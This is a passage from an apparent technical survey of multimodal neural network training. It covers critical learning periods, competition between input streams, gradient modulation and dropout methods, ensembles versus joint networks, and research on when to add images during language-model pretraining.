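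*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) later showed that early deprivation can have some lasting effects even in linear networks. The researchers gave a network two pathways and stopped one from learning for the first 150 epochs. By then the other pathway had learned all the features, so the blocked pathway had no remaining error to learn from. Blocking it late in training had almost no effect. The researchers also reproduced Guillery's result by permanently removing one feature from the open pathway. The blocked pathway later learned only that feature.

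The network's overall answers were correct in every case, so only each pathway's contribution had changed. To test for harm on new data, the same researchers trained linear networks to fill in the missing entries of 100 × 100 tables, first a complicated one and then a simpler one. With 2,000 known entries, long training on the first table made predictions on the second worse, but with 3,000 or more it did no harm. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) draws a distinction that applies here. The blocked pathway in the linear model can still learn, but the other pathway has already learned the task.

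### Train together, or reconstruct one source from the other

Kleinman and colleagues conclude that developers should train on all the streams from the start. They warn that encoders trained separately on text, images or sound may never learn synergistic information once they are connected.

They also propose a remedy that encourages the network to relate its sources. They hid 75 percent of the patches in a pair of video frames and trained the network to reconstruct them. The network can do this better by using both frames when something hidden in one is visible in the other. They trained it this way for 800 epochs, 200 of them with unrelated frames, and then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs to name actions. With this method, an early disturbance did little harm.

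This is promising, but the training schedule changed along with the objective. The reconstruction network trained for far longer, and its learning rate rose again at the start of fine-tuning, which may have helped it recover. Its units also tended to specialise in one frame or the other even when it was trained without disturbance, so specialised units are not always a sign of damage, at least when more layers follow them.

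Joint training doesn't guarantee a good start for every stream either. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition*, trained a network on sound and video together, and the sound dominated the early epochs. The video encoder alone reached 35.14 percent accuracy after 50 epochs and 35.36 percent after 100, so 50 more epochs barely helped. If early experience is decisive, a network can learn too little from a weak stream early on, even when that stream is present from the first step.

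### How permanent is the damage?

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect of early blur, then nearly eliminated it by resetting the learning rate to its original value when the images became clear. In the original experiment, the rate fell by 3 percent every epoch, so a network that first saw clear images after 60 epochs learned from them at only about 16 percent of the starting rate. With the reset, the network almost caught up with one that had never seen blur.

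Achille and colleagues had anticipated this objection and also found a critical period with a constant learning rate. But that rate was 1/50 of the starting rate in their main experiment. The constant rate that Kleinman and colleagues used for two streams was lower still, at 1/150 of their usual starting rate. Keeping the rate constant rules out its decline as the only cause, but doesn't show that a network would fail to recover at a high rate. Pawlak tested only one stream, so we don't know whether a reset would also rescue a neglected second stream.

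Pawlak also found that the problem can occur without blur. Starting with just 1,000 clear images did more lasting damage than starting with blurred ones, and resetting the learning rate removed that damage completely.

Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, argue that early blur can be useful. Their schedule, which gradually sharpens the images over the first fifth of training, reduced errors on corrupted images by up to 8.3 percent and only slightly lowered accuracy on clean ones. However, on the small photographs that Achille and colleagues used, the blur-only phase ends after 40 epochs, about when a delay began to do severe damage in Achille and colleagues' experiment. After that, a fifth of the images are still blurred and the rest are sharp, so the result hardly contradicts the finding that a longer delay does harm.

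In language learning, the late input can be clear and complete. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models on one language and then another, or on both together. The models learned the second language at least as well when it came later, but they forgot the first if training on it stopped. They showed both human patterns, difficulty with a late language and retention of an early one, only when the researchers penalized changes to weights important to the first language.

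*Lost but not erased* (2026) reaches a different conclusion with speech models trained like international adoptees, who stop hearing their first language in childhood. It argues that a critical period can arise without a biological clock, because the learner needs to keep its basic sound statistics stable. The two results may be compatible. A text model receives words as ready-made units, while a speech model has to learn low-level features of sound, and early blur damaged similar low-level features in vision networks.

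### Is a blurred or false stream like a missing one?

When engineers connect images to a finished language model, it has been trained on no images at all, rather than on months of blurred ones. Achille and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters, because the lasting damage was milder when they replaced the early images with random noise than when they blurred them. A network learns nothing about images from noise, so it doesn't learn, as it does from blur, that images have no fine detail.

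Giving a network noise is also different from giving it no input. The researchers chose noise because a network given only blank input quickly learns a trivial answer and then cannot train on new data. But memorising labels for noise patterns still changes the weights, whereas an encoder added later can start with fresh ones.

The animal evidence fits this distinction. A kitten with one eye sewn shut still gets degraded input through that eye, because a closed eyelid lets through some blurred light. Rearing animals in complete darkness slows the development of their visual circuits and extends the critical period, according to *CNS critical periods*. Xu and colleagues cite dark-reared cats that learned to combine sight and sound after a few weeks of paired sessions. A system that gets no input can therefore stay more open to later learning than one that gets bad input, but it still needs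 suitable experience to catch up.

The blocked pathway in the linear model is closer to a stream that arrives late. Its failure to learn is a reason to worry about connecting streams in stages, although both pathways in that model receive the same input, so the first can learn everything the second could have offered. A picture usually contains information that a caption lacks, which leaves some error for a late image encoder to learn from. How much it learns will depend on whether the training task requires that information.

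The mismatched photographs imitate separately trained encoders better than the video experiment does. While the two halves were mismatched, Kleinman and colleagues gave each its own output, so each pathway could learn from correct labels. They describe no such arrangement for the video network, where each label came from one of two unrelated videos, chosen at random. If that network had only one output, the label was wrong for one of its frames whenever the videos showed different actions, which could do harm that separate training would not.

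A more direct test would leave one stream out completely at first, then connect it with a fresh learning rate and compare the result with joint training on a task that needs both streams. Kleinman and colleagues did not run that comparison, so their evidence does not fully support their warning about separately trained encoders.

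## Can joint training be repaired without separating the inputs?

If some other change makes joint training work, a learner doesn't need stages. Engineers have tried many such changes, but not all of them test whether stages are necessary. Some apply to networks whose encoders all start from random weights. Others protect a part that has finished training from a new part that hasn't, so the training was already staged.

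### Slowing the stream that is ahead

In the clip-labelling network, sound and picture learn from the same leftover error, and the faster stream uses it up. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, slow the faster stream down. Their network feeds both encoders' features into one linear classifier, so its score for each label is a sound part plus a picture part plus a constant. To estimate how well the sound is doing, they take the sound part and half the constant, convert the scores to probabilities, and read off the probability of the correct label. They do the same for the picture. If r is the sound's total over a batch of clips divided by the picture's, they multiply each step of the sound encoder by

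k = 1 − tanh(α·r) if r > 1, and k = 1 otherwise

The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the method slows the dominant encoder. Suppose the sound gives the correct label an average probability of 0.6 and the picture gives it 0.3. Then the ratio r is 2, and with α = 0.3 the sound encoder learns at about 46 percent of its normal speed. The picture encoder's steps keep their usual multiplier of 1, so it benefits only because the error lasts longer. In the two-stream linear equations, with strengths of 2 and 0.5, slowing all the sound's weights to a quarter of their normal speed would make both streams grow at the same initial rate.

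With a strong enough brake, this comes close to staging, even though both streams are present throughout. If α is 1 and the sound is three times as confident as the picture, k is 0.005, and the sound encoder is practically frozen until the picture catches up.

Smaller steps also reduce the random variation in the gradient from batch to batch. That variation seems to help networks generalise, so Peng and colleagues add random noise to the gradient. They tested the method on CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 short clips of actors expressing emotions. Plain joint training reached 51.7 percent accuracy, slightly below the 52.5 percent of a network given only sound. Slowing the dominant stream raised this to 59.0 percent, and adding noise as well raised it to 61.9 percent. But noise without any slowing reached 60.2 percent, which means much of the improvement may have little to do with balance. On VGG-Sound,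 the full method raised accuracy from 49.1 to 50.6 percent, and noise alone reached 50.3 percent. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that the encoders in their repaired networks did not surpass the best single-stream models.

*Classifier-guided Gradient Modulation for Enhanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) describes a later method that changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. The method feeds the network one stream at a time, replacing the others with zeros or another fixed value, to calculate the gradient that each stream would produce alone. It then pushes the joint gradient towards a weighted average of these directions. Each joint step therefore partly imitates separate training, without separate phases.

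### Hiding a stream at random

Stream dropout removes one stream from some of the training examples. In the toy network, the average change in the picture's weight *v* was proportional to E[yp] − u·E[sp] − v. If the sound is missing from a fraction *q* of the clips, this becomes

E[yp] − (1 − q)·u·E[sp] − v

With a strength of 2 for the sound, 0.5 for the picture, and a correlation of 0.2, fully learning the sound left the picture with a strength of only 0.1. Hiding the sound half the time raises that to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.25, it would give the picture a strength of 0.25 instead of 0. But the network has to use the same weights with and without sound, so they are no longer the best ones for clips that have both. An engineer who expects microphones to fail might accept that.

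On the clips without sound, the network trains on the picture alone. But these clips are scattered through training, so if dropout works, single-stream practice may not have to come first to be useful.

The evidence for hiding one stream during training is modest. In the CREMA-D comparison by Peng and colleagues, hiding the sound raised accuracy from 51.7 to 54.4 percent, and hiding the picture raised it to 53.3 percent. Since hiding either stream helped, part of the benefit may come from making the training clips harder to memorise. Gradient-Blending, which gives each stream its own loss, reached 56.8 percent in the same comparison.

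Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, monitor which stream is ahead and either drop its features with a probability that changes during training (dropout) or weaken its gradient (gradient modulation). Dropping the features immediately leaves the other encoder a larger error to learn from, while weakening the gradient only slows the decline of the existing error.

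### Do balanced networks beat separate ones?

A simpler alternative is to train a separate network on each stream and average their scores for each label. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov compared such ensembles with joint networks that had the same encoders and practically the same number of weights. They reran the balancing methods using the original code. They also prepared a clean version of CREMA-D, because data leakage between training and testing had inflated the results in several earlier papers.

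| Method | Accuracy on clean CREMA-D |
|---|---|
| Plain joint training | 56.7% |
| Gradient modulation | 56.7% |
| Best of six balancing methods | 65.0% |
| Two sound networks | 58.2% |
| Two picture networks | 62.8% |
| One sound network and one picture network | 71.1% |

Gradient modulation gave no improvement here, and four of the six balancing methods did worse than two networks that never heard the sound.

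The joint network can, in principle, compute exactly what the mixed ensemble computes, because its linear classifier adds evidence from the two encoders, as averaging does. The joint network's lower score must therefore come from how it learned. This is good evidence that a shared loss can damage encoders and that current balancing methods repair only part of the damage. The ensemble keeps the streams completely separate during training.

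Burenko and Vetrov also made artificial pairs of streams from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. When one stream drew on 95 percent of the photographs and the other on 5 percent, the joint network reached 34.0 percent accuracy, compared with 78.5 percent for two networks trained on the stronger stream. With an even split, the joint network reached 82.5 percent and the mixed ensemble 86.9 percent. Letting the streams exchange information in earlier layers hardly changed the joint network's results.

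The advantage was smaller when training did not start from scratch. In a test of detecting sarcasm from text and images with pretrained encoders, small ensembles only matched the best balancing methods, though larger ones did better. In classifying speakers' sentiments as positive or negative, a plain joint ensemble reached 80.0 percent, against 77.2 percent for three single-stream networks chosen by Burenko and Vetrov's rule. But three networks trained only on the text reached 80.7 percent, so the rule had mostly picked the wrong streams.

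An ensemble cannot learn synergistic information, because none of its members receives both streams. The Hateful Memes dataset is designed so that a classifier needs both the picture and its caption. The image network reached 51.4 percent accuracy, the text network 71.3 percent and the joint network 72.4 percent. Joint training beat the ensembles here, but by so little that it may not have learned to combine the streams. Burenko and Vetrov suggest that the image encoder may only have allowed the text encoder to train for longer before overfitting. If the joint network had the same linear classifier as in their main experiments, it could only add up the evidence from each stream. A network with more layers after the streams are combined would be a better test.

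### When training across streams does not help

Balancing makes sense only if the weaker stream contains useful information. Van Assel and colleagues investigated when it does under their two label-free objectives, alignment (matching paired representations) and prediction.

Both can go wrong when the streams share irrelevant information. In the clip-labelling network, for example, the recording room might affect both the echo in the sound and the background of the picture. Van Assel and colleagues use a linear model in which the useful signal has variance κ² in each stream, with added noise of variance γ_x in the first stream and γ_y in the second. The irrelevant features have a correlation of ν between the streams and a standard deviation of σ_y in the second stream, which is the one to be predicted. In the simplest version, the objectives recover the useful signal if

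alignment: κ² / √((κ² + γ_x)(κ² + γ_y)) > ν
prediction: κ² / √(κ² + γ_x) > ν·σ_y

Alignment rescales each stream first, so only correlations matter. Prediction tries to explain as much of the target's variation as possible, so it is drawn to large irrelevant features. If κ², γ_x and γ_y are all 1, the left-hand sides are 0.5 and about 0.71, and all four outcomes are possible:

| Correlation of irrelevant features (ν) | Their size in the target (σ_y) | Alignment | Prediction |
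|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 0.3 | 3 | succeeds | fails |
| 0.6 | 1 | fails | succeeds |
| 0.8 | 1 | fails | fails |

The model covers prediction of a whole stream. It leaves out masked prediction, the method with which Kleinman and colleagues protected their video network.

Van Assel and colleagues tested the theory on stars, pairing the spectrum of each star's light with measurements of its brightness over time. With brightness data from the Kepler telescope, alignment explained 62 percent of the variation in the stars' ages, compared with 43 percent for the spectra alone and 47 percent for the brightness data alone. With data from the TESS telescope, the best cross-stream method explained 43 percent, less than the 50 percent for the spectra alone. No cross-stream method beat the spectra on the other two tasks either.

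In both cases, the encoders were trained separately and then frozen, so competition between untrained encoders can't explain the failure with TESS, and training the streams in stages didn't prevent it. A few hundred labelled pairs are often enough to predict the outcome, which could save an engineer from trying to repair a pairing that would bring little benefit. But the formulas assume linear encoders and unlimited data, and they don't apply directly to a joint network trained on labels.

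Van Assel and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that, in a related model, fitting the streams in sequence recovers the signal better than fitting them jointly.

### Gates that start closed

When engineers add images to a finished language model, the main danger is that new, random layers will disrupt what the model already does. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, inserted new layers that read image features between the layers of a frozen language model. If *h* is the signal passing through the language model and *g* is the output of a new layer, the next layer receives

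h + tanh(α)·g

Here α is an adjustable weight that starts at zero, so the gate is closed at first and the model gives exactly the same answers as before. The gradient for the weights inside the new layer contains the factor tanh(α), so it is zero on the first step, but the gradient for α is not zero because it depends on *g*. This means α changes first, and the new layer starts to learn as the gate opens. This is staging on a very small scale, and gradient descent sets its timing.

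Removing the gate from a 3-billion-parameter version lowered its overall score on five benchmarks from 70.7 to 66.5 and made training unstable. Letting the pretrained language model change, instead of freezing it, lowered the overall score more, to 62.7. The score on questions that need outside knowledge fell from 42.1 to 33.7, but one video-captioning score rose slightly. This fits Alayrac and colleagues' explanation that the language model was forgetting its earlier training.

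A language model that started from random weights scored only 57.8, but this is weak evidence against joint training. It had not been trained on any of the text used to train the model it was compared with, and these test runs were shorter than the main ones.

### Training a small connector first

A simpler way to join two trained parts is to put a single matrix between them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built a model called LLaVA this way. Its image encoder turns a picture into features *Z*, and an adjustable matrix *W* converts them into the kind of input that the language model normally receives for words:

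H = W·Z

LLaVA was trained in the same two stages as LoopVL. First only *W* learned, from 595,000 captioned images, and then *W* and the language model learned together. By the second stage *W* produced reasonable inputs, so the language model didn't have to adapt to random ones.

Skipping the first stage lowered LLaVA's accuracy on a set of science questions from 90.92 to 85.81 percent. However, *Prismatic VLMs* (2024) reports that training the connector and the language model together from the start improved results across a range of tests (p = 0.00558) and used less computing power.

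The difference may be due to data. When Liu and colleagues skipped the first stage, they also removed its 595,000 captioned images and trained only on the science questions, which numbered fewer than 13,000. Their result therefore shows that the model needed more examples of images with text, but not that the connector had to see them first. The Prismatic result is better evidence on whether the first stage is needed. But its models began with a trained language model and a trained image encoder, so the larger stage, training those two parts, still came first.

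Developers have since moved away from small connectors. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards models that process several streams together throughout the network, but still lists competition between streams as a problem of joint training.

### Blocking the gradient instead of waiting

A similar problem arises when engineers train a model that already handles images and text to control a robot. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) added a smaller module of 300 million parameters to a pretrained vision-language model to produce smooth, continuous movements. The new module starts with random weights, and in ordinary joint training its errors pass back into the pretrained model and can damage it.

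Their method, knowledge insulation, blocks those errors. The new module has its own weights and reads the larger model's internal features through the attention layers. A stop-gradient operation passes the features forward as usual but treats them as constants when the training program calculates the gradient. If θ is the larger model's weights,

∂L(continuous movements)/∂θ = 0

The larger model still has to learn about movement, or its features will be of little use to the new module. So it trains on the same movements as the module, converted into discrete tokens that it predicts like words, along with general image and text data. An earlier model from the same company, Physical Intelligence, first trained on the tokens and added the movement module later. Knowledge insulation combines these two stages by training both parts at the same time.

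Driess and colleagues compared this with the same training without the block. In one test, a robot had to put requested items in a drawer in a room it had never seen. The robot with the insulated model performed best, while the one trained without the block had trouble following the instructions. A robot whose vision-language model was frozen scored 0 percent, because the model's features had never been adapted to robots. An older model that learned only from continuous movements, without the block, needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear a table about as well as the insulated one.

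On the table-clearing task, robots also followed instructions well without the gradient block if their training included general image and text data. Keeping the old data in the mixture apparently protects much of the same knowledge as the block. Each robot result comes from only 10 attempts per task, and on DROID, a public set of robot tasks, the insulated model's lead over the older one was within the margin of error (0.55 ± 0.09 against 0.49 ± 0.09). Training the insulated model takes about 20 percent more computation per step, but less overall because it learns faster.

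The comparison with sight and sound is also imperfect because movement is an output rather than an input. But Driess and colleagues show that a new part can be connected to the old part from the first step of this training without its errors reaching the old part.

### Phases that keep or drop the earlier streams

Some developers still separate the streams. *A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals* (2026) describes CARMEN, a model for monitoring patients during surgery and intensive care. In its first phase of training, the attention layers cannot pass information between signals, so the model has to fill in hidden parts of each signal from that signal alone. The second phase removes this restriction and adds an objective that links the signals. The developers worried that a model trained on the signals together would rely on the heartbeat rhythm that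 many of them share before it had learned the shape of each one.

That is a plausible reason for a separate phase, but CARMEN also keeps its single-signal objectives in the second phase. With those objectives, the model learns from a separate error for each signal, which might prevent the problem even if attention were open from the start. A run with all the objectives and open attention from the first step would show whether the separate phase helps.

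Training in phases does more harm when each new phase replaces the last. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, all six orders of text, image description and image generation did worse on visual tasks than joint training with the same amount and proportions of each kind of data. Mixing in 12.5 percent of the earlier material to limit forgetting helped slightly but left a large gap.

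## When should images be added to a language model?

The usual way to build a vision-language model is to attach a pretrained image encoder to a finished language model, train on captioned images, and then fine-tune on questions about images. Keh and colleagues list nine model families from 2022 to 2025 that followed this plan or a close variant. Five of the nine used no plain text while training on images.

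Adding images after training on text suits anyone who already has a language model, since training one costs far more than adding images to it. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, Han and colleagues object that the images then have to fit into features shaped by text alone. If both streams are present from the start, each can adapt to the other. They list Gemini, Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5 among the models that have moved to this approach.

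The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists scores for adding images at different points in training, with the total amounts of text and image data held fixed.

| Images start at | Image share from then on | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
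| 50% | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| 80% | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Adding images earliest gave the best score on everything except text reasoning, where it was a tenth of a point behind. Its largest lead was 4.8 points, on visual reasoning. The report recommends starting early with a low share of images, but the table can't show whether the early start or the low share matters more.

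The released model's training may not have followed this advice. Glenn K. Lockwood's notes on *Kimi K2.5* identify its language backbone as Kimi K2, the company's earlier model, so the company apparently added images to a model it had already trained on a great deal of text.

### How much text should come first?

Keh and colleagues trained about 300 models. In their main timing experiment, they trained copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on another 28 billion tokens each, 90 percent text and 10 percent captioned images, and then fine-tuned them on visual questions. Models that were first given images 80 percent of the way through text training scored about 2 percent higher, averaged over six tasks, than models given images after text training had finished. On one of these tasks, repeating some runs with a second random seed changed the score by at most 0.6 points, so the difference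 is probably not due to chance.

Keh and colleagues got a very different result when they started from random weights. With only 28 billion tokens of training in total, adding captioned images made the model worse at both text and vision, and even a 1 percent share of images did harm. The model that answered visual questions best had seen no images until fine-tuning. They take this as a sign that an early period of text-only training is important, but acknowledge that the runs were short. A network needs some command of language to answer questions about pictures, and 28 billion tokens may have been too few to learn it.

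Han and colleagues found almost the opposite in their trillion-token experiment. As the text-only phase grew from zero to 800 billion tokens, their models got worse at answering general visual questions and spatial questions, reading charts and documents, and generating images. Text scores improved at first, then levelled off between 600 and 800 billion tokens.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A later start meant more text in the Keh experiment and fewer images in the Han experiment, so each design favoured the schedule that won. This does not explain the drop in the Keh results between 80 and 100 percent, where the model with more text did worse. The learning rate may have caused that. On the schedule Keh and colleagues describe, the rate had fallen to about 0.001 by the 80 percent mark, but the finished model restarted at 0.003, which may have disrupted more of what it had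 learned.

Another experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters. One version received images about halfway through its planned text training. The other finished its text training, was trained on the same number of extra tokens, all plain text, and was first given images in fine-tuning. The first version did better on six of seven visual tests, by more than 5 points on three. This supports including images in pretraining, but it doesn't show that images must be added before text training ends, because the second version had no captioned images in pretraining.

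Adding images at 80 percent also reduced text ability, which Keh and colleagues measured as accuracy above guessing, averaged over nine tests. The copy they started from scored 25.7, then 21.3 after training on the mixture and 15.4 after fine-tuning. The finished language model scored 29.7, so most of the gap between it and the fine-tuned copy came from training on images and visual questions.

Text helps vision, but it may not need to come first. In another experiment, Han and colleagues trained models on 50 billion tokens of visual data mixed with zero to 200 billion tokens of text. Scores on every group of visual tests rose with the amount of text, even though the text was mixed in from the start rather than introduced first. Orders that put vision first, as in a child's development, were among those that did worse on visual tasks than joint training.

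### Giving every schedule the same data

Han and colleagues also compared two models with 13.5 billion parameters, each trained on 2 trillion tokens, while trying to keep the amounts of text and image data the same. One model received an even mixture of text and visual data throughout. The other received no visual data for the first 60 percent of training, then a higher proportion of it for the rest.

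| Measure | Images from the start | Images after 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Language accuracy | 52.9 | 51.8 |
| Visual questions, average | 41.4 | 40.7 |
| General visual questions | 51.5 | 49.9 |
| Charts and text in images | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Image-generation loss (lower is better) | 0.261 | 0.269 |

Starting early still gave better results overall, but the advantage on visual questions was less than a point, and results were worse on charts and text in images. The shortage of images may therefore have caused much of the steep decline in the first experiment.

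Even this comparison has a problem, because half of 2 trillion tokens is 1 trillion, but the last 40 percent of training contains only 800 billion. If the shares are counted in tokens, the late model could not have received the same amount of visual data within the same budget. If its final training data was almost all visual, its lower language score could come from finishing with very little plain text.

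### A formula for the trade-off

Liew and colleagues tried to predict the effects of timing with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. It predicts two losses, one on captions and one on plain text. Let *D* be the number of text-only tokens at the start, *M* the number of tokens after images arrive, and *R* the share of captioned-image data in that second phase. For a model of fixed size,

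loss = L₀ + A·E^(−α) ± B·ρ(R)·Φ(M)

The first term, L₀, is the loss that would remain after unlimited training. The second describes ordinary learning. It shrinks as the effective amount of data, *E*, grows, and *A* and α set its size and speed. For the caption loss,

E = w·D + [R + w(1 − R)]·M

The exchange rate *w*, the value of a text token relative to a caption token, was 0.013. A thousand tokens of plain text helped the model predict captions about as much as 13 tokens of captioned images. Text loss has a similar formula with the roles reversed, in which a caption token was worth about 0.44 of a text token.

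The last term describes a shift towards the new kind of data. It lowers the caption loss and raises the text loss. *B* is the largest possible shift, and the mixture determines how much of it occurs:

ρ(R) = kR / (kR + 1 − R)

The value of ρ is 0 with no captions and 1 with only captions. The constant *k* measures how strongly captions influence the model compared with text, and it is 1.95 in the formula for caption loss and 0.105 in the formula for text loss. Raising the caption share from 45 to 78 percent therefore increases ρ from 0.61 to 0.87 in the caption formula and from 0.08 to 0.27 in the text formula. Most of the damage to the model's performance on text occurs at high caption shares.

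The shift also takes time to build up:

Φ(M) = 1 − [1 + (kR + 1 − R)·M/τ]^(−β)

Φ starts at 0 when images arrive and approaches 1 as training continues. The constants τ and β determine how quickly.

If the total amounts of text and captions are fixed, the starting time does not affect *E*, which for captions is the caption total plus *w* times the text total. Timing then matters only through the later mixture and how long the model trains on it. The law has no term for the effect of early experience, so it cannot represent a critical period. It still predicted caption losses in runs outside the fitted data to within about 0.01. That is some evidence against applying Kleinman and colleagues' warning about late streams to this case, although predicting captions does not directly test combining two streams.

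Liew and colleagues then trained models on about 56 billion tokens with different starting times.

| Text-only tokens first | Caption share afterwards | Caption loss, 300M | Text loss, 300M | Caption loss, 1B | Text loss, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 1.149 | 3.410 | 0.966 | 3.026 |
| 17 billion | 63% | 1.098 | 3.457 | 0.930 | 3.079 |
| 25 billion | 78% | 1.049 | 3.534 | 0.903 | 3.159 |
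| 34 billion | 100% | 0.990 | 6.314 | 0.871 | 5.854 |

A later start lowered the caption loss and raised the text loss. The text losses in the last row are extreme because those models finished training without any plain text. Liew and colleagues left that case out when fitting the text law, but the same trade-off appears in the first three rows.

The caption advantage of the latest start over the earliest fell from 0.159 in the smaller model to 0.095 in the larger one. To account for model size, Liew and colleagues add a term that falls as the number of parameters, *N*, increases, and multiply the shift by N^(−γ). They estimate that γ is 0.5 for captions and practically zero for text, so a model four times as large should have half the caption advantage and the same text penalty. The larger model is about four times the size of the smaller one, and its caption advantage was 40 percent lower,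 a somewhat slower decline than the law implies.

Lower caption loss did not lead to better answers about images. A model that has only been pretrained often can't follow the format of a multiple-choice question, so Liew and colleagues turned each possible answer into a statement and checked which statement the model assigned the highest probability. On a test called MME, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 70.6 percent with images from the start, 70.9 percent with a caption share of 78 percent, and 68.4 percent when images were added latest. The test has 1,158 pairs of statements, so sampling error alone is more than one percentage point. A second test, GQA, showed no consistent trend either. Scores on text benchmarks, however, fell as text loss rose.

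Liew and colleagues conclude that developers should generally add images early, since adding them late harms text performance with no apparent benefit for vision. This advice is reasonable for a developer training a new model, but it relies on visual tests that may be too noisy to detect a modest benefit in such small models. The researchers also kept the learning rate constant in these runs. Lowering it towards the end of training narrowed the gap between early and late starts.

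Their law predicts that the caption advantage of a late start shrinks towards zero as models grow but never becomes a disadvantage, so it does not explain why the earliest start was best for vision in the Kimi comparison. The Kimi tests measured answers rather than caption loss, and answering a question about an image also requires language, which the early start preserved slightly better. If the learning rate fell during training, that would also have put the late images at a disadvantage.

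### Do models that receive images late ignore them?

Han and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call vision laziness. A model with strong language abilities can often predict what a picture shows from the surrounding words, so training pushes it less to learn from the picture. This resembles the unimodal phase in the linear theory, except that the first stream's advantage comes from being trained earlier.

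They looked for signs of it in follow-up runs that gave every model the same amount of mixed training after a text-only phase of up to 800 billion tokens. A transformer has attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. These models had separate feed-forward layers for image tokens, which started from random weights in every run, so differences between runs couldn't come from how long those layers had already trained.

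Han and colleagues took four measurements, in one set of models trained to describe images and another trained to generate them:

- the average size of the image feed-forward layers' activity during training
- the size of the learned representations of the two markers that open and close an image in the input
- the activity of the image feed-forward layers when the finished model was processing an image
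- the share of attention that went to the image, from the words when describing it and from other parts of the image when generating it

All four fell as the text-only phase grew longer.

The first three are indirect. A feed-forward layer adds its output to a running signal, so the size of the output is hard to interpret without knowing the size of that signal, which may also depend on earlier text training. The markers could have shrunk simply because Han and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero at every step. If it applied to the markers, it would have shrunk them throughout the text-only phase, when no images appeared. Attention is more relevant, but a better language model might also need to attend to an image less often to get the same information.

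Liew and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the image and measuring how much worse their models did. At 1 billion parameters, the models that received images late in training used them about as much as the others. Having the image raised accuracy on GQA by 13.9 percentage points in the model trained with images from the start, and by 13.2 points in the one that received them last. On MME, the benefit was 11.3 points for the earliest start, 12.8 for the second latest and 10.9 for the latest.

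This doesn't rule out vision laziness in larger models. The longest text-only phase in the Liew experiment was about 34 billion tokens, while Han and colleagues used up to 800 billion. Repeating the test on the Han models would show whether their lower internal activity goes with less use of the image.

### Which layers should text and images share?

A model that receives text and images from the start can be built with or without a separate image encoder. Shukor and colleagues found that small models had a lower loss without one, but the difference disappeared as the models grew. The loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.0492) without a separate encoder and C^(−0.0494) with one, where *C* is the amount of computation used in training. Either way, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11 percent.

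Models without a separate encoder also trained faster and used less memory. Han and colleagues cite these results to support connecting images early, although the models did not differ in when images were connected.

Han and colleagues investigated sharing inside the transformer by training models on 50 billion tokens of each stream and comparing them with models trained on one stream alone. They measured text performance by perplexity, which is calculated from the average loss and is lower for better models. Negative numbers in the table mean joint training helped.

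| Layers kept separate for text and images | Change in text perplexity | Change in image loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feed-forward and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| All, including the final normalisation | about 0 | about 0 |

When text and images shared all their weights, both did worse than they would have alone. With separate feed-forward layers, both did better than alone, but most of that benefit disappeared when attention was separate too. Han and colleagues suggest that text and images need their own processing capacity but gain from exchanging information through attention. The competition here is for weights, whereas the linear theory describes competition for a shared error.

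However, the experiment paired each kind of data with an unusually easy version of the other. The images were plain coloured backgrounds when text was measured, and the text was repeated letters when images were measured. When Han and colleagues used real photographs instead, text perplexity was 0.075 worse than with text alone, even with separate feed-forward layers. Separating the layers also increases the total number of weights, from 1.5 billion to 2.3 billion in their standard model, so some of the improvement may come from the extra capacity.

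A related design, tested at a larger scale, sends each token through 16 of 256 small feed-forward networks, with one reserved for text and one for images. It scored 52.9 percent on language and 41.4 percent on visual questions, compared with 52.0 and 40.5 percent for a conventional model. But it had 13.5 billion parameters and the conventional model had 3.5 billion, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the two reserved networks.

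### The stage hidden in the image encoder

Adding images "from the start" usually means from the start of the language model's training. The timing experiments by Keh, Han and Liew all used SigLIP or its successor SigLIP 2, image encoders that had already been trained on large numbers of images paired with text. So even the runs that added images earliest relied on an earlier training stage, as *Youtu-VL 2.0* did. Liew and colleagues also list Kimi K2.5 as having a pretrained encoder. An and colleagues call that model "mid-fusion" because it has a separate encoder, while Han and colleagues call it "early-fusion" because of its training schedule.

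The encoder's earlier training matters a lot. When Keh and colleagues replaced the SigLIP encoder with a simple layer for raw image patches, their overall vision score fell from 0.461 to 0.156, while the text score stayed the same. They froze the encoder in their main experiments because they judged that this worked better in small models, but in their table, scores on one visual test are about 10 points higher without freezing. Either the table or the description must be wrong, so it's unclear whether freezing helped.

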